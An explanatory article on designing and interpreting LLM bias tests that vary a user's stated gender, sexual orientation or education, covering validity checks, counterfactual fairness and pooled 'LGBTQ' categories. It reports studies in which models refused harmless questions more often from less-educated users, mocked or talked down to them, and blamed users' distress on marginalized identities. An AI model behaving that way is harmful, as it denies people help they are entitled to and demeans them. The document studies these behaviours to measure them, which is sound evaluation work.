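# Gender, sexual identity and education as prompt variables in language model evaluation: what the categories measure and how to report their limits

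## What a demographic prompt variable is and what makes it valid

A large language model generates text in response to a written prompt. Its answer can depend on anything in the prompt, including details about the person asking. To look for unequal treatment, researchers send a model the same request several times, changing only a few words about a person ("the user is a woman", "I did not finish school"), and compare the answers. Anything an evaluator deliberately changes in this way is a prompt variable. It is a demographic prompt variable when the changed words concern gender, schooling, religion or similar characteristics.

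Researchers run these tests because a model might refuse some groups of people more often than others, mislead them, or talk down to them. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, added short user biographies before multiple-choice questions and tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users with little schooling than when the prompt had no biography. Claude Opus refused almost 11% of the questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, against 3.61% with no biography. The researchers read the refusals by hand and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's replies to less educated users and in under 1% of its replies to highly educated ones.

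Those models are old now, and the differences may no longer appear in refusals. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a sentence such as "I'm gay." or "I'm an immigrant." to social-media posts about suicidal thoughts and distress, then collected replies from six models. With one exception, refusal rates for marginalized and majority identities differed by at most two percentage points. But several models named a marginalized identity as a cause of the writer's distress more often than a majority one. In one pair of replies to the same post, which mentioned rent, the cause given was "financial worries" for a White writer and "your immigration status" for an immigrant.

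### An invented test

This example test and its numbers are invented. An evaluator collects 200 borderline requests, which are harmless but look harmful enough that a model declines some of them, such as how to open the lock on one's own shed. The evaluator sends each request six times, once unchanged and once after each of five sentences: "The user is male", "The user is female", "The user is LGBTQ", "The user is educated" and "The user is uneducated". That makes 1,200 prompts. The score is the refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines.

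Out of 200 requests from each user, the model refuses 20 (10%) from the "male" user, 20 (10%) from the "female" user and 40 (20%) from the "LGBTQ" user. These results do not establish that the model refuses LGBTQ people twice as often as it refuses men and women.

This test has two prompt variables, one with three levels (the values a prompt variable can take) and one with two. A contrast is the difference between the average results of two levels, or of two sets of levels. Here, the contrast between "LGBTQ" and "male" is 10 percentage points. The baseline is the version with no added sentence, and the contrast is hard to interpret without it. A baseline refusal rate of 10% would mean that the word "LGBTQ" raises refusals, while a rate of 20% would mean that the words "male" and "female" lower them. The evaluator never puts a gender sentence and an education sentence in the same prompt, so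 the test cannot reveal an interaction, which is the amount by which the effect of one variable depends on the level of another.

The cue is the text that signals the category to the model. Here it is a bare label, but a name, a dialect, a short biography or an earlier conversation can also serve as the cue.

All five added sentences describe the person the model is talking to, so each is a user persona. A model persona is someone the model is told to speak or judge as. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the research the same way, into personalization for users and role-playing by models. The two are easy to confuse because they often use identical labels. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, studied false refusals, meaning refusals of safe requests, with 15 personas such as "a Black person" and "a transgender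 woman". Their prompts asked how such a person would classify a text, so these are model personas. In some of the refusals they describe, the model declines to play the part, objecting that it is an AI without personal opinions. A prompt that only describes the user gives the model little reason to object in this way, so a refusal rate from one kind of persona is poor evidence about the other.

The levels in the invented test overlap because "male" and "female" describe gender, while "LGBTQ" combines sexual orientation and transgender status. The 20% therefore cannot be attributed to any single characteristic.

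### What the category words mean

Most of the definitions needed here are in the US National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), in which an expert panel recommended what surveys and clinics should ask. The panel defines sex by a cluster of bodily traits: genitals, secondary sex characteristics, gonads, chromosomes and hormones. In one person, these traits usually, but not always, indicate the same sex.

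Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a woman, a man, non-binary or another gender. It is one part of gender, which also includes how people present themselves and what their culture expects of them. Transgender status is whether a person's gender differs from the sex they were assigned at birth. People whose gender matches that sex are cisgender. Some people who are transgender by this definition do not call themselves transgender.

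Sexual orientation covers whom a person is attracted to, whom they have relationships with, and what they call their orientation. These don't always match. The panel's examples include a woman who is attracted to men and identifies as lesbian. Sexual identity is the name people give their own orientation, such as straight, gay or bisexual, and the National Academies call it "sexual orientation identity". Some papers also use "sexual identity" to include gender identity, so a reader has to check each use.

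Everyone has a sex, a gender identity and a sexual orientation. When a list of levels mentions orientation only for minorities, it is easy to forget that straight people have one too. "LGBTQ" is an umbrella category, one level that pools several groups.

Educational attainment is the highest level of schooling a person has completed. It is narrower than knowledge or intelligence, and distinct from social class.

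### Constructs and the words that stand in for them

A prompt contains words that are supposed to stand for a person's gender, sexual identity or education, not the characteristics themselves. Psychologists have had terms for this gap since the 1950s. The construct is the idea that a study wants to measure or vary, and the operationalization is the procedure or wording that stands in for it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, give the example of hunger. A researcher can reasonably operationalize hunger as the number of hours since an animal last ate. But if the researcher means the body's need for food, the hours are not an equivalent measure, because they leave out how much energy the animal has spent. Construct validity is the degree to which an operationalization captures its intended construct and not something else.

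*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this vocabulary to the study of algorithms. One of its examples is a set of American health-care models meant to find the patients with the greatest need for extra care. Many of these models used the cost of care as a proxy for need. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care, and in one such model only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black. This harm came from treating cost as equivalent to need and did not require race as an input to the model.

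A prompt test can go wrong in at least two places, because it has to operationalize the outcome as well as the demographic category. To measure refusal, for example, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues counted replies that opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Goel and colleagues had another language model judge each reply, and they also counted generic reassurance that could follow almost any post. A reply that began "I'm sorry you are going through this" and went on to help would be a refusal under the phrase rule but probably not under the judge's. The phrase rule is tolerable for classification tasks, where replies are unlikely to express sympathy, but it would be a bad choice for posts about distress.

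A further difficulty is that the evaluator manipulates the category. Cronbach and Meehl wrote about tests that measure something already present in a person. In a prompt test there may be no person, only a sentence that the evaluator wrote. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues that research on language models therefore also needs a second tradition, which deals with cause and effect in experiments. In Lin's example, a prompt states that everyone agrees with some claim and then asks for the model's view. The answer may well shift, but not necessarily because of anything like the human wish to belong. Similarly, the word "uneducated" may change a model's answers without showing how the model would respond to someone who left school at sixteen.

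Evaluators can also write their own assumptions into the wording. Sharma, Mampally and colleagues warn in *Behavioral Coherence* that an evaluation can then return the structure its author supplied. To guard against this, they took the questions for their study of abortion stigma from an existing 20-item scale instead of writing new ones. In the invented test, for example, an evaluator who lists "LGBTQ" as one option gets one number for it, which then looks like evidence that the group is a unit.

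### Four checks on validity

Jacobs and Wallach stress that construct validity comes in degrees, and they divide it into seven aspects. One of these, face validity, is just whether a result looks plausible. The invented test would probably pass that check, so face validity is weak evidence on its own. Four other checks matter most for a demographic prompt variable.

A prompt variable has content validity if its levels cover the construct they are supposed to represent. Cronbach and Meehl applied the term to tests, whose items should sample the whole field of interest. The levels "male" and "female" leave out non-binary people. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used five gender levels (a man, a woman, a transgender man, a transgender woman and a non-binary person). Even five levels cannot guarantee full coverage, because people in different cultures and periods have understood gender differently.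 An evaluator can state which understanding the study uses, as Jacobs and Wallach recommend for contested constructs like this one.

A demographic prompt variable has convergent validity when different operationalizations of it agree. The idea goes back to *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959), which puts reliability and validity on one scale, with agreement between very similar methods showing reliability and agreement between very different methods showing validity. Getting the same refusal rate from "The user is female" and "The user is a woman" is therefore mostly evidence of reliability. Getting it again from an earlier conversation in which the user's gender comes up naturally would be much stronger evidence of validity. Such agreement is also harder to get. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions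 About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different cues for the same group produced only partly overlapping results.

Agreement between two measures can also be misleading, because both may have the same flaw. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two systems for predicting crime would probably agree if both relied on arrest records, but both would miss crimes that led to no arrest. Similarly, the prompts "The user is LGBTQ" and "I am LGBTQ" might both produce a 20% refusal rate and still share a defect.

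Campbell and Fiske insisted on checking discriminant validity, which is whether a measure stays distinct from measures of other constructs, because a test can be invalid if it correlates too strongly with a test of something else. Their classic example is a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Its memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, while each part correlated with the matching part of a general mental test at .31 to .48. A person's score on the comprehension part, for example, was therefore better evidence of general comprehension than of any separate social ability.

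Campbell and Fiske concluded that every test mixes a trait with a method, and so does a demographic cue. "The user is LGBTQ" names a category, but it is also an odd personal disclosure at the start of a request about a shed lock, and that oddness might explain some refusals. One way to separate the effect of the category from the effect of disclosure is to add a personal detail that does not name an identity under study. Goel and colleagues did this with "student" and "teacher". Models linked those details to the writer's distress in at most 1.4% of replies, whereas one model linked "immigrant" to it in 34% of replies on one of the datasets. Personal disclosure alone cannot explain a gap that large.

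External validity, in the experimental tradition that Lin draws on, is whether a result carries over to real use. For language models, this covers other prompts, tasks and models as well as other people. Results can differ greatly between models alone. When Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked models to rate offensive language under a persona, Llama2-13B refused 87.36% of the time and the newer Llama3.2-3B refused 0.10% of the time, so a finding about the first model would not have helped anyone deploying the second.

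Applying a result to people requires a different kind of evidence. Sharma and colleagues say that claims about real users need separate support, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that their set-up, a biography followed by an exam question, does not often occur in ordinary use. The invented test is even less like ordinary use. Hardly anyone starts a request by describing themselves in the third person, and most of the people "LGBTQ" is meant to represent would just ask about the lock.

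## Deciding what question the demographic variable is to answer

In the invented test, the model refused 20% of requests from the "LGBTQ" user and 10% from the "male" user. Someone writing up that gap might use it to support any of four claims:

1. The wording claim: adding these words to a prompt changes the output.
2. The category claim: the model reacts to the category, however the prompt signals it.
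3. The real-use claim: members of the group get different answers when they use the model.
4. The harm claim: the difference leaves them worse off.

Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, so an evaluator has to pick one before writing any prompts. Better statistics cannot make a test built for the wording claim support the harm claim, which also needs evidence about other cues, real users and consequences.

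### What each claim needs

To test the wording claim, the evaluator sends the same requests with and without the added sentence, using enough requests and repeats to rule out chance. The most important design choice is the comparison, which can be the unchanged request or a neutral disclosure such as "The user is a teacher". The finding covers only one sentence, one set of requests and one version of a model, which is sometimes enough. For example, a company whose app copies "The user is LGBTQ" from a stored profile into every prompt has good reason to find out how that exact sentence affects the model's responses.

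The category claim needs convergent validity, meaning that several very different cues must produce similar results. For a gay man, the cues could be the label, a passing mention of his husband, and an earlier conversation about coming out to his parents. The claim therefore depends on the choice of cues and on evidence that the model interprets each one as intended.

The real-use claim requires knowing how many members of the group reveal that they belong to it, in what words, and what they ask for. To continue the invented example, suppose the model refuses 10% of borderline questions at baseline and 20% when the user mentions being LGBTQ. If 5% of LGBTQ users mention it when they ask such a question, the average refusal rate for all LGBTQ users would be 10.5% (0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 10%). That is half a point above the baseline, compared with a gap of 10 points in the test. A test can also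 understate the gap. The label might have no effect, while the same people get different answers because of their dialect, spelling or subject matter, which the test held constant. It therefore matters whether the requests and cues come from actual conversations or were invented by the evaluator.

To support the harm claim, the evaluator has to measure an outcome that matters to the user. Refusals are easy to count, but some do more harm than others. Someone locked out of a shed can search the web, but someone asking whether two medicines are safe together may act on a bad answer. The evaluator also has to decide, before seeing the results, whether the two users should get the same answer.

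### What "the effect of gender" can mean when only text changes

Nobody's gender changes during a prompt test, so "the effect of gender" has to be shorthand for something else. The usual formal starting point is counterfactual fairness, which the computer scientists Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) for systems that make predictions about people. A prediction is fair in this sense if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. In the notation of Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, the condition is:

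P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides describe the same person, whose protected attribute A, such as race or sex, is a and whose other observed features X are x. Ŷ(a) is the prediction for that person as they are, and Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the system would have made had the attribute been a′. Every possible prediction y must be equally likely on both sides.

Changing the attribute in the formula also changes whatever the attribute causes, so the other features are not all held fixed. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of a certain race also tend to drive red cars, though they are no more aggressive than other drivers. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge them. This pricing violates counterfactual fairness, because changing a driver's race would also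 change the likely colour of the car, and so the price.

Computing such a counterfactual requires a causal model, a set of equations describing what causes what. The analyst uses the known facts to estimate the person's hidden traits, sets the attribute to its new value and recalculates everything that depends on it. The equations are a strong assumption, as Fawkes and colleagues show with data on law-school applicants. The usual models imply that the men who applied, had they been born female, would have had the same distribution of grades and test scores as the women who applied. But some of those men might never have taken the entrance test if they had been born female and society had steered them away from law.

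Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, adapted the idea to prompts. They fill one template in two ways, so that the prompts differ only in the words that give race or gender. The responses should then match in their conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone, though not word for word. This test needs no causal model of the person, but it answers a narrower question. The insurer's counterfactual driver may have a different car, but here the request stays the same, so the test leaves out any effect gender might have had on what the person asked or how they phrased it.

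Political scientists have faced a similar problem with race, which no experimenter can assign. In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) proposed treating race as a bundle of separable elements and studying them individually. In the 2025 lecture *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen advise choosing an element that bears on the research question and that someone can change. In their table of surnames, about 90% of people named Washington and about 75% of people named Jefferson are Black. For gender, the elements might include a stated identity, a first name, a title, pronouns and a role such as stay-at-home parent. An evaluator who changes only the first name can then report the result as the effect of one element of gender.

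In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), the philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann deny that the elements can be separated so neatly. Causal models assume modularity, meaning that it is possible to change one causal link without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption fails when one thing is part of what another thing is. On their account, Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection are part of what makes the category "Catholic" what it is, rather than causes or effects of being Catholic. It is easy to describe a single Catholic who never goes to Mass. But if all Catholics went to Saturday services at a temple instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing.

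Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The standard causal analysis treats choice of department as an effect of sex that an analyst can hold constant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that mathematics' status as a male subject is part of what sex means in society, so holding department constant removes part of what is being studied.

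The same problem occurs in prompts. Changing "I'm a woman and I stay at home with my children" to "I'm a man and I stay at home with my children" changes more than the speaker's gender. The second sentence also describes a less common arrangement, and a model trained on human writing may respond to that.

This objection has a good reply, at least for the wording claim. The evaluator decides which sentence goes with each request, independently of the request's content and the user, so any difference in the outputs, apart from chance, must come from the sentence. In causal inference terms, the experiment identifies the sentence's effect. The dispute is over what to call that effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, accept that researchers can test for discrimination, but want them to state what they take the category to be and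 what fair treatment of its members would require.

What a prompt test measures could be called the effect of a perceived characteristic, as opposed to an actual one, a term Greiner and Rubin proposed in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011). The term suits prompt tests fairly well, since the model has only the text to go on. But changing one perception also changes others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine a woman moving her mouth and waving a small stick in a society that believes in witches. An onlooker sees a witch casting a spell if she has a pointy hat and warts, but a lady talking to herself if she has a flat hat and no warts. The hat and warts change what she seems to be doing as well as who she seems to be. Similarly, a request about opening a shed lock could look like a chore or a burglary depending on the sentence before it.

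In an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than résumés with Black-sounding ones. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, the philosopher Naftali Weinberger (2023) defends the more ambitious description of this experiment as a test of race, arguing that names are reliable signals of race outside the experiment. Bertrand and Mullainathan had checked their names against birth certificates and a survey. They left out Maurice and Jerome, disproportionately African-American names that the people surveyed did not perceive as such.

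Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) make the condition more exact in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson object, an experimenter may say that redness caused the peck, provided that the bird would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Similarly, an evaluator who changes a first name may speak of an effect of gender to the extent that other ways of changing the user's gender would have changed the output by about as much. A claim about the category therefore needs evidence from several cues. If the cues give different results, the evaluator should describe each result as an effect of the cue that was changed.

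The right name also depends on what else the swap changes. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that counterfactual fairness requires someone to choose which alternative worlds to compare. If a user writes, "My husband and I want to adopt," changing the user's stated gender from woman to man turns a different-sex couple into a same-sex one. Changing "husband" to "wife" as well keeps it a different-sex couple. Weinberger discusses the same choice in a legal dispute about a man who loses his job for being married to a man. He lost it because of his sex if he is compared with a woman married to a man, but because of his sexual orientation if he is compared with a woman married to a woman. No fact about the man settles which comparison is right, so an evaluator has to say which one the test makes.

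### Facts the prompt leaves out

A prompt gives few facts about a person, and a model can fill in the rest differently for each level of the variable being tested. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025) shows this with simulated shopping. The researchers gave each of 40 supermarket products 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price. They then asked GPT-4o-mini to fill in details that the prompt had left out. They meant to change only the current price, but at higher prices the model also supplied a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for the competing product and a longer time to expiry.

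They then asked the model 50 times, for each product at each price, whether the customer would buy, and asked 1,000 people similar questions. As the price rose, the people bought less. The simulated customers bought more at first and then less, even when the price of zero was excluded.

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous question. "The price is $6" can mean that someone has set the price at $6, or that it happens to be $6 today. On the second reading, the price is a clue to other things, such as what kind of shop this is. They write the two readings as P(Y | do(D)) and P(Y | D), where Y is the purchase, D is the price, and "do" marks a value set from outside. Models learn mainly from observational data, in which prices are clues. People make such inferences too. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) report in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* that calling a country "a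 democracy" affects survey respondents' beliefs about where it is.

Replacing the price with "The user is uneducated" can raise the same problem. In much of the text that models learn from, little schooling is associated with low income and manual work, and sometimes with being older or speaking another first language. A model could infer any of these. If its answer about a loan becomes shorter and more cautious, the cause might be the schooling or an income the model inferred from it. An evaluator can check for such inferences the way Gui and Toubia did, by giving the model each version of the prompt with blanks to fill in for the user's age, income, job and first language. Different entries for "educated" and "uneducated" would show what else the model associates with each word, but would not prove that it uses those associations in an ordinary reply.

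A model may guess at a user's other traits, such as income, and whether this is a problem depends on the question. If the evaluator wants to know how the model treats someone who calls themselves uneducated, the guesses are part of the treatment. A worse answer still counts as an effect of that self-description, even if the model gave it because it assumed the user was poor. But if the claim is that schooling changes the answers given to users with the same income, the guesses are confounders, other causes that vary along with the one under study. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find that research on prosecutors' decisions often blurs this distinction. Some researchers adjust for criminal record and social class and still present the result as the effect of perceived race, although Black-sounding names themselves trigger beliefs about both.

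Stating all the missing facts, so that the model has nothing to guess, works only up to a point. When Gui and Toubia added demographic details to their prompts, the simulated demand curves improved. But when they also stated the competing product's price, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than its competitor and never when it cost more, unlike real shoppers. This is focalism, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever a question mentions. In another trial, the researchers increased the number of stated characteristics from 14 to 30 in twelve stages, and the error against real people's choices fell at first and later rose.

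If a prompt reads "The user left school at sixteen, is 45, earns an average salary, grew up speaking English and works as a bookkeeper", the model may treat every detail as something the answer should address. It may also react to a combination of facts because the combination is rare. A more modest approach is to choose one or two facts that offer a serious rival explanation, such as income in a question about loans, and to run the test with and without them. If the gap between education levels barely changes when both users have the same stated income, guesses about income probably do not explain it.

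Gui and Toubia's remedy was to tell the model about the experiment, including the fact that the price was random. This reduced the error in every model they tested, by 1% to over 60%. Telling the model this makes sense for predicting how people will behave, but it would ruin most tests of unequal treatment. Real users don't tell the model that their education was chosen at random, and a model may behave differently when the prompt reveals a test.

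### When equal answers are the right standard

A gap between two answers is unfair only if the answers should have been the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that the word "discrimination" both describes an action and judges it. On this view, a causal difference cannot establish discrimination without an account of what is fair.

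Demir and colleagues built such judgements into their data. They collected about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender and gave each pair one of three labels. A pair is invariant if both users should get the same response, dependent if a good response needs the demographic information, and agnostic if either approach is acceptable. Anyone labelling a pair as dependent had to cite the specific content that should differ. The researchers call the labels contestable, and they chose not to release their scoring rubrics because they did not want to present them as the truth.

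The shed lock is an invariant case, as are most requests for help with code or spelling. The answers to some medical questions, such as which cancer screenings someone is due for, should depend on the person's anatomy, and identical lists for men and women would leave some people without a test they need. But gender is only a rough guide to anatomy. A transgender man who has a cervix needs cervical screening, and a woman whose cervix has been removed usually does not. An evaluator who counts every difference between answers for "man" and "woman" as bias would therefore penalize good advice, as would one who expects the same difference when the user is transgender.

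Education is often harder to label. Someone who mentions leaving school at sixteen might welcome a mortgage explanation in plainer words or might find it insulting, but leaving out the risk of rising interest rates would be wrong in either case. Evaluators can handle this by scoring aspects of the answer separately, as Demir and colleagues did for the substance of the advice, assumptions about the person's capability, tone, and unrequested remarks about demographics. A yes-or-no test can miss most of these. One of the team's training methods did well on benchmarks with fixed answer choices, but the trained model still inserted short phrases about the person's group in open-ended replies.

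Answers can also be equal across groups and still be bad. Counterfactual fairness does not depend on how good a prediction is, as Kusner and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that refused everyone would satisfy it. An evaluator who wants to make the harm claim therefore has to measure the quality of the answers as well as the gap between them.

An evaluator can also assess harm by keeping the user's identity fixed and asking what the user would have to do to get a different result. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, define unfairness in terms of opportunity and effort. In their example, an employer hires every majority applicant but only those minority applicants who are qualified. An evaluator could adapt this to the invented test by counting the follow-up messages each user has to send before the model explains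 how to open the lock. The refusal is a nuisance if the "LGBTQ" user only has to add that the shed is their own, but a complete loss of help if no explanation works.

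## Keeping gender, transgender status and sexual orientation apart

An evaluator who has settled on a question still needs to choose levels that fit it. The invented test's "male", "female" and "LGBTQ" overlap, so they are not three separate levels of one variable. A gay man is both "male" and "LGBTQ", and a straight transgender woman is both "female" and "LGBTQ".

Replacing "male" with "LGBTQ" also removes the user's gender from the prompt and adds a hint about orientation or transgender status. A difference in refusals could come from either change.

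### What the National Academies recommend

The National Academies panel's five principles for collecting data on sex, gender and sexual orientation include one on precision, which says that "one construct should not be used as a proxy for another". Surveys often break this rule. The question "Are you male or female?" is used to measure sex in the US National Health Interview Survey and gender in Pew Research Center surveys. When a question doesn't specify sex or gender, respondents have to decide which to report, and people using the data can't tell which one any particular respondent chose.

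Better wording fixes only part of this. Strictly, "male" and "female" refer to sex, while "man" and "woman" refer to gender, but the panel notes that most people do not recognise the distinction. A model trained on their writing probably reproduces the same loose usage. "The user is female" is therefore ambiguous, and "The user is a woman" may be only slightly clearer.

For surveys, the panel favours a two-step measure, which asks separately for sex assigned at birth and current gender. The National Academies describe anyone whose two answers differ as having transgender experience. This method identifies a wider range of transgender people than a single question asking whether someone is transgender. The panel also recommends collecting gender by default, and sex only where bodily traits matter, as in preventive screening.

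Prompt tests can also separate gender from transgender status. Comparing "a woman" with "a transgender woman" changes transgender status but not gender, whereas comparing "a woman" with "a transgender person" changes transgender status and also removes gender. The two-step measure also matters when an evaluator compares a model with survey data. Some people whom a two-step survey counts as transgender would never write "I am transgender", so a prompt containing that sentence does not represent the whole group well.

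The panel also criticized the acronym "LGBTQI+" for conflating gender with sexual orientation. "Sexual and gender minority" keeps them distinct, but fewer people know the phrase, and it is less explicit about whom it includes. The panel used both terms, depending on the context.

Gender and sexual orientation are easy to mix up because words for orientation usually relate a person's own gender to the gender of their partners. "Lesbian", for example, conveys both gender and orientation. Keeping the two apart means being able to change one while the other stays the same, even though they are related.

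### What a pooled level hides

Suppose that the evaluator in the invented test never wrote the word "LGBTQ". Instead, a third of the prompts in that group described a gay man, a third a lesbian and a third a non-binary person, and the evaluator reported the average. Two very different models could both produce the 20% refusal rate:

| User | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gay man | 25% | 10% |
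| Lesbian | 25% | 10% |
| Non-binary person | 10% | 40% |
| Average | 20% | 20% |

Men and women with no stated orientation were refused 10% of the time. Model A refused gay men and lesbians more often than that, and Model B refused non-binary people more often. A developer would have to look for a different fault in each model, and the average does not show which fault is present.

The average also depends on the mix of users in the prompts, so it can change even when the models don't. If non-binary users made up a tenth of the prompts and the rest were split equally between gay men and lesbians, Model A would average 23.5% and Model B 13%.

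If the prompt contains the term "LGBTQ", the 20% is a result about that acronym and cannot be broken down by group. The acronym might trigger an association with political argument, for example, that a man's mention of his husband would not. The result therefore does not show that the model refuses gay men more often.

This cancelling-out happens in real evaluations too. *WinoQueer-NL* (Beuk and Spanakis, 2026) presents a Dutch test of 42,906 sentence pairs. Each pair makes the same stereotyped statement about a minority group and a majority group, as in "Daan is gay and confused" and "Daan is straight and confused". The bias score is the percentage of pairs for which a model scores the minority version as more likely, so 50% is neutral. The average across models was about 50%, but scores reached 97% for sentences about transgender people and fell as low as 6% for sentences about gay people.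 The average also depends on how often each label appears, and 48% of the pairs use the umbrella labels "LGBTQ" or "queer" while only 9% use "transgender".

Two groups can have nearly the same pooled "LGBTQ" figure but very different mixes of sexual orientations within it. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) tabulates the sexual orientations that models assigned to people of different genders and ethnicities. In one set of results for Llama 3.1 70B, 98% of the men and all of the women fell under "LGBTQ". Of the men, 96% were homosexual and 2% bisexual, while 6% of the women were homosexual and 94% bisexual.

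Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026) pooled identities more carefully in *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* They sent 50 real questions from a mental-health website to ChatGPT 5.3, each in three versions: unchanged, with "I identify as straight" in front, and with an LGBTQIA+ identity in front. To avoid tying the LGBTQIA+ condition to one identity, they varied the identity across questions among gay, lesbian, bisexual, queer and transgender. This also kept the wording closer to something a person might write, such as "I am a lesbian". They found more unsupported assumptions in responses to the LGBTQIA+ version than in responses to either of the others.

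That finding holds for the mixture of identities, but the design cannot separate their effects. "Straight" is the counterpart of "lesbian", not of "transgender", since many transgender people are straight. Because each question was paired with only one minority identity, any difference between the lesbian and transgender prompts might also come from the questions themselves. Running all five identities on all 50 questions would have solved the second problem, but it would have required 250 prompts in that condition instead of 50, each needing three runs and human coding.

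### Crossing gender with orientation

The usual way to separate two characteristics is to test every combination of them. Suppose the evaluator replaces the "LGBTQ" level with four users, and the refusal rates are these:

| | Straight | Gay or lesbian |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 10% | 20% |
| Woman | 10% | 12% |

The orientation effect is the gap between gay and straight users, averaged over men and women:

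Orientation effect = ½ × [(gay man − straight man) + (lesbian − straight woman)]
= ½ × [(20 − 10) + (12 − 10)] = 6 points

The interaction is the difference between those two gaps:

Interaction = (gay man − straight man) − (lesbian − straight woman)
= (20 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 8 points

The average gap of 6 points doesn't describe men or women very well, because the gap is 10 points for men and 2 for women. The interaction and its formula therefore belong next to the average in any write-up. The formula is needed because statistical software can print different numbers for the same interaction, depending on how it codes the levels.

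Averaged across the two orientations in the table, the refusal rate is 15% for men and 11% for women, a gender effect of 4 points. Straight men and straight women have the same rate, so the effect comes entirely from the 8-point gap between gay men and lesbian women. An evaluator who tested only straight users would have concluded that gender makes no difference.

The bottom right-hand cell uses the word "lesbian" instead of "gay", so the interaction might be due to vocabulary. *PRIDE* (Menke and Hagendorff, 2025) provides evidence that wording can matter this much. It reports an English test of the same kind as the Dutch one, in which Mistral 7B scored about 60 for "lesbian" and 94 for "sapphic", a less common word for women attracted to women. Adding "a gay woman" to the invented test would check for this. If the refusal rate for that phrase is also about 12%, the noun "lesbian" is probably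 not responsible for the interaction.

*When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) analyzed gender and orientation together in the social class that 12 models gave to fictional people they invented. Class differed by orientation within each gender and by gender within each orientation. For example, several GPT models put bisexual women mostly in the middle class, while the class of bisexual men varied more. Separate tables for gender and orientation would not have shown this pattern.

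Transgender status is harder to cross with gender. The National Academies' definition of "transgender" includes people with non-binary identities, so "cisgender non-binary person" makes little sense as a level. Together, the two variables give five workable levels: cisgender man, transgender man, cisgender woman, transgender woman and non-binary person. The first four form a square like the one above, which lets an evaluator calculate the effect of transgender status and its interaction with gender. Non-binary people need a separate comparison.

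"Straight" and "gay" are also awkward to apply to non-binary people, because they usually rely on a comparison between two genders. Some people do hold such combined identities, however. *Cruising Queer HCI on the DL* (2024), a review of research on LGBTQ+ people and computing, gives non-binary lesbians as an example of people who belong to both gender and sexual minorities. "Bisexual" is easier to use in a comparison across all three genders, because "a bisexual man", "a bisexual woman" and "a bisexual non-binary person" are all ordinary descriptions.

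### How existing datasets divide people

At least one well-known dataset uses "male", "female" and "LGBTQ" together as labels. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of machine learning benchmarks, includes CivilComments-WILDS, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Each comment also has eight yes-or-no flags for the identities it mentions: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. A comment about a gay man can have both the "male" and the "LGBTQ" flag. A prompt test that gave each user only one of "male", "female" and "LGBTQ" could not represent him as both. The flags also describe the people a comment mentions, who may be unlike its writer.

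*Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) cites Common Voice, a large public collection of recorded speech, as an example of a scheme that forces a choice. Contributors can pick only one of male/masculine, female/feminine, non-binary or transgender as their gender. A transgender man therefore has to choose between "male" and "transgender", although he is both. Another dataset, Casual Conversations v2, offers "transgender man" and "transgender woman" alongside "cis-man", "cis-woman" and "non-binary", which is much better, though still imperfect. When a smaller project let speakers describe themselves freely, some combined trans, non-binary and masculine in one description.

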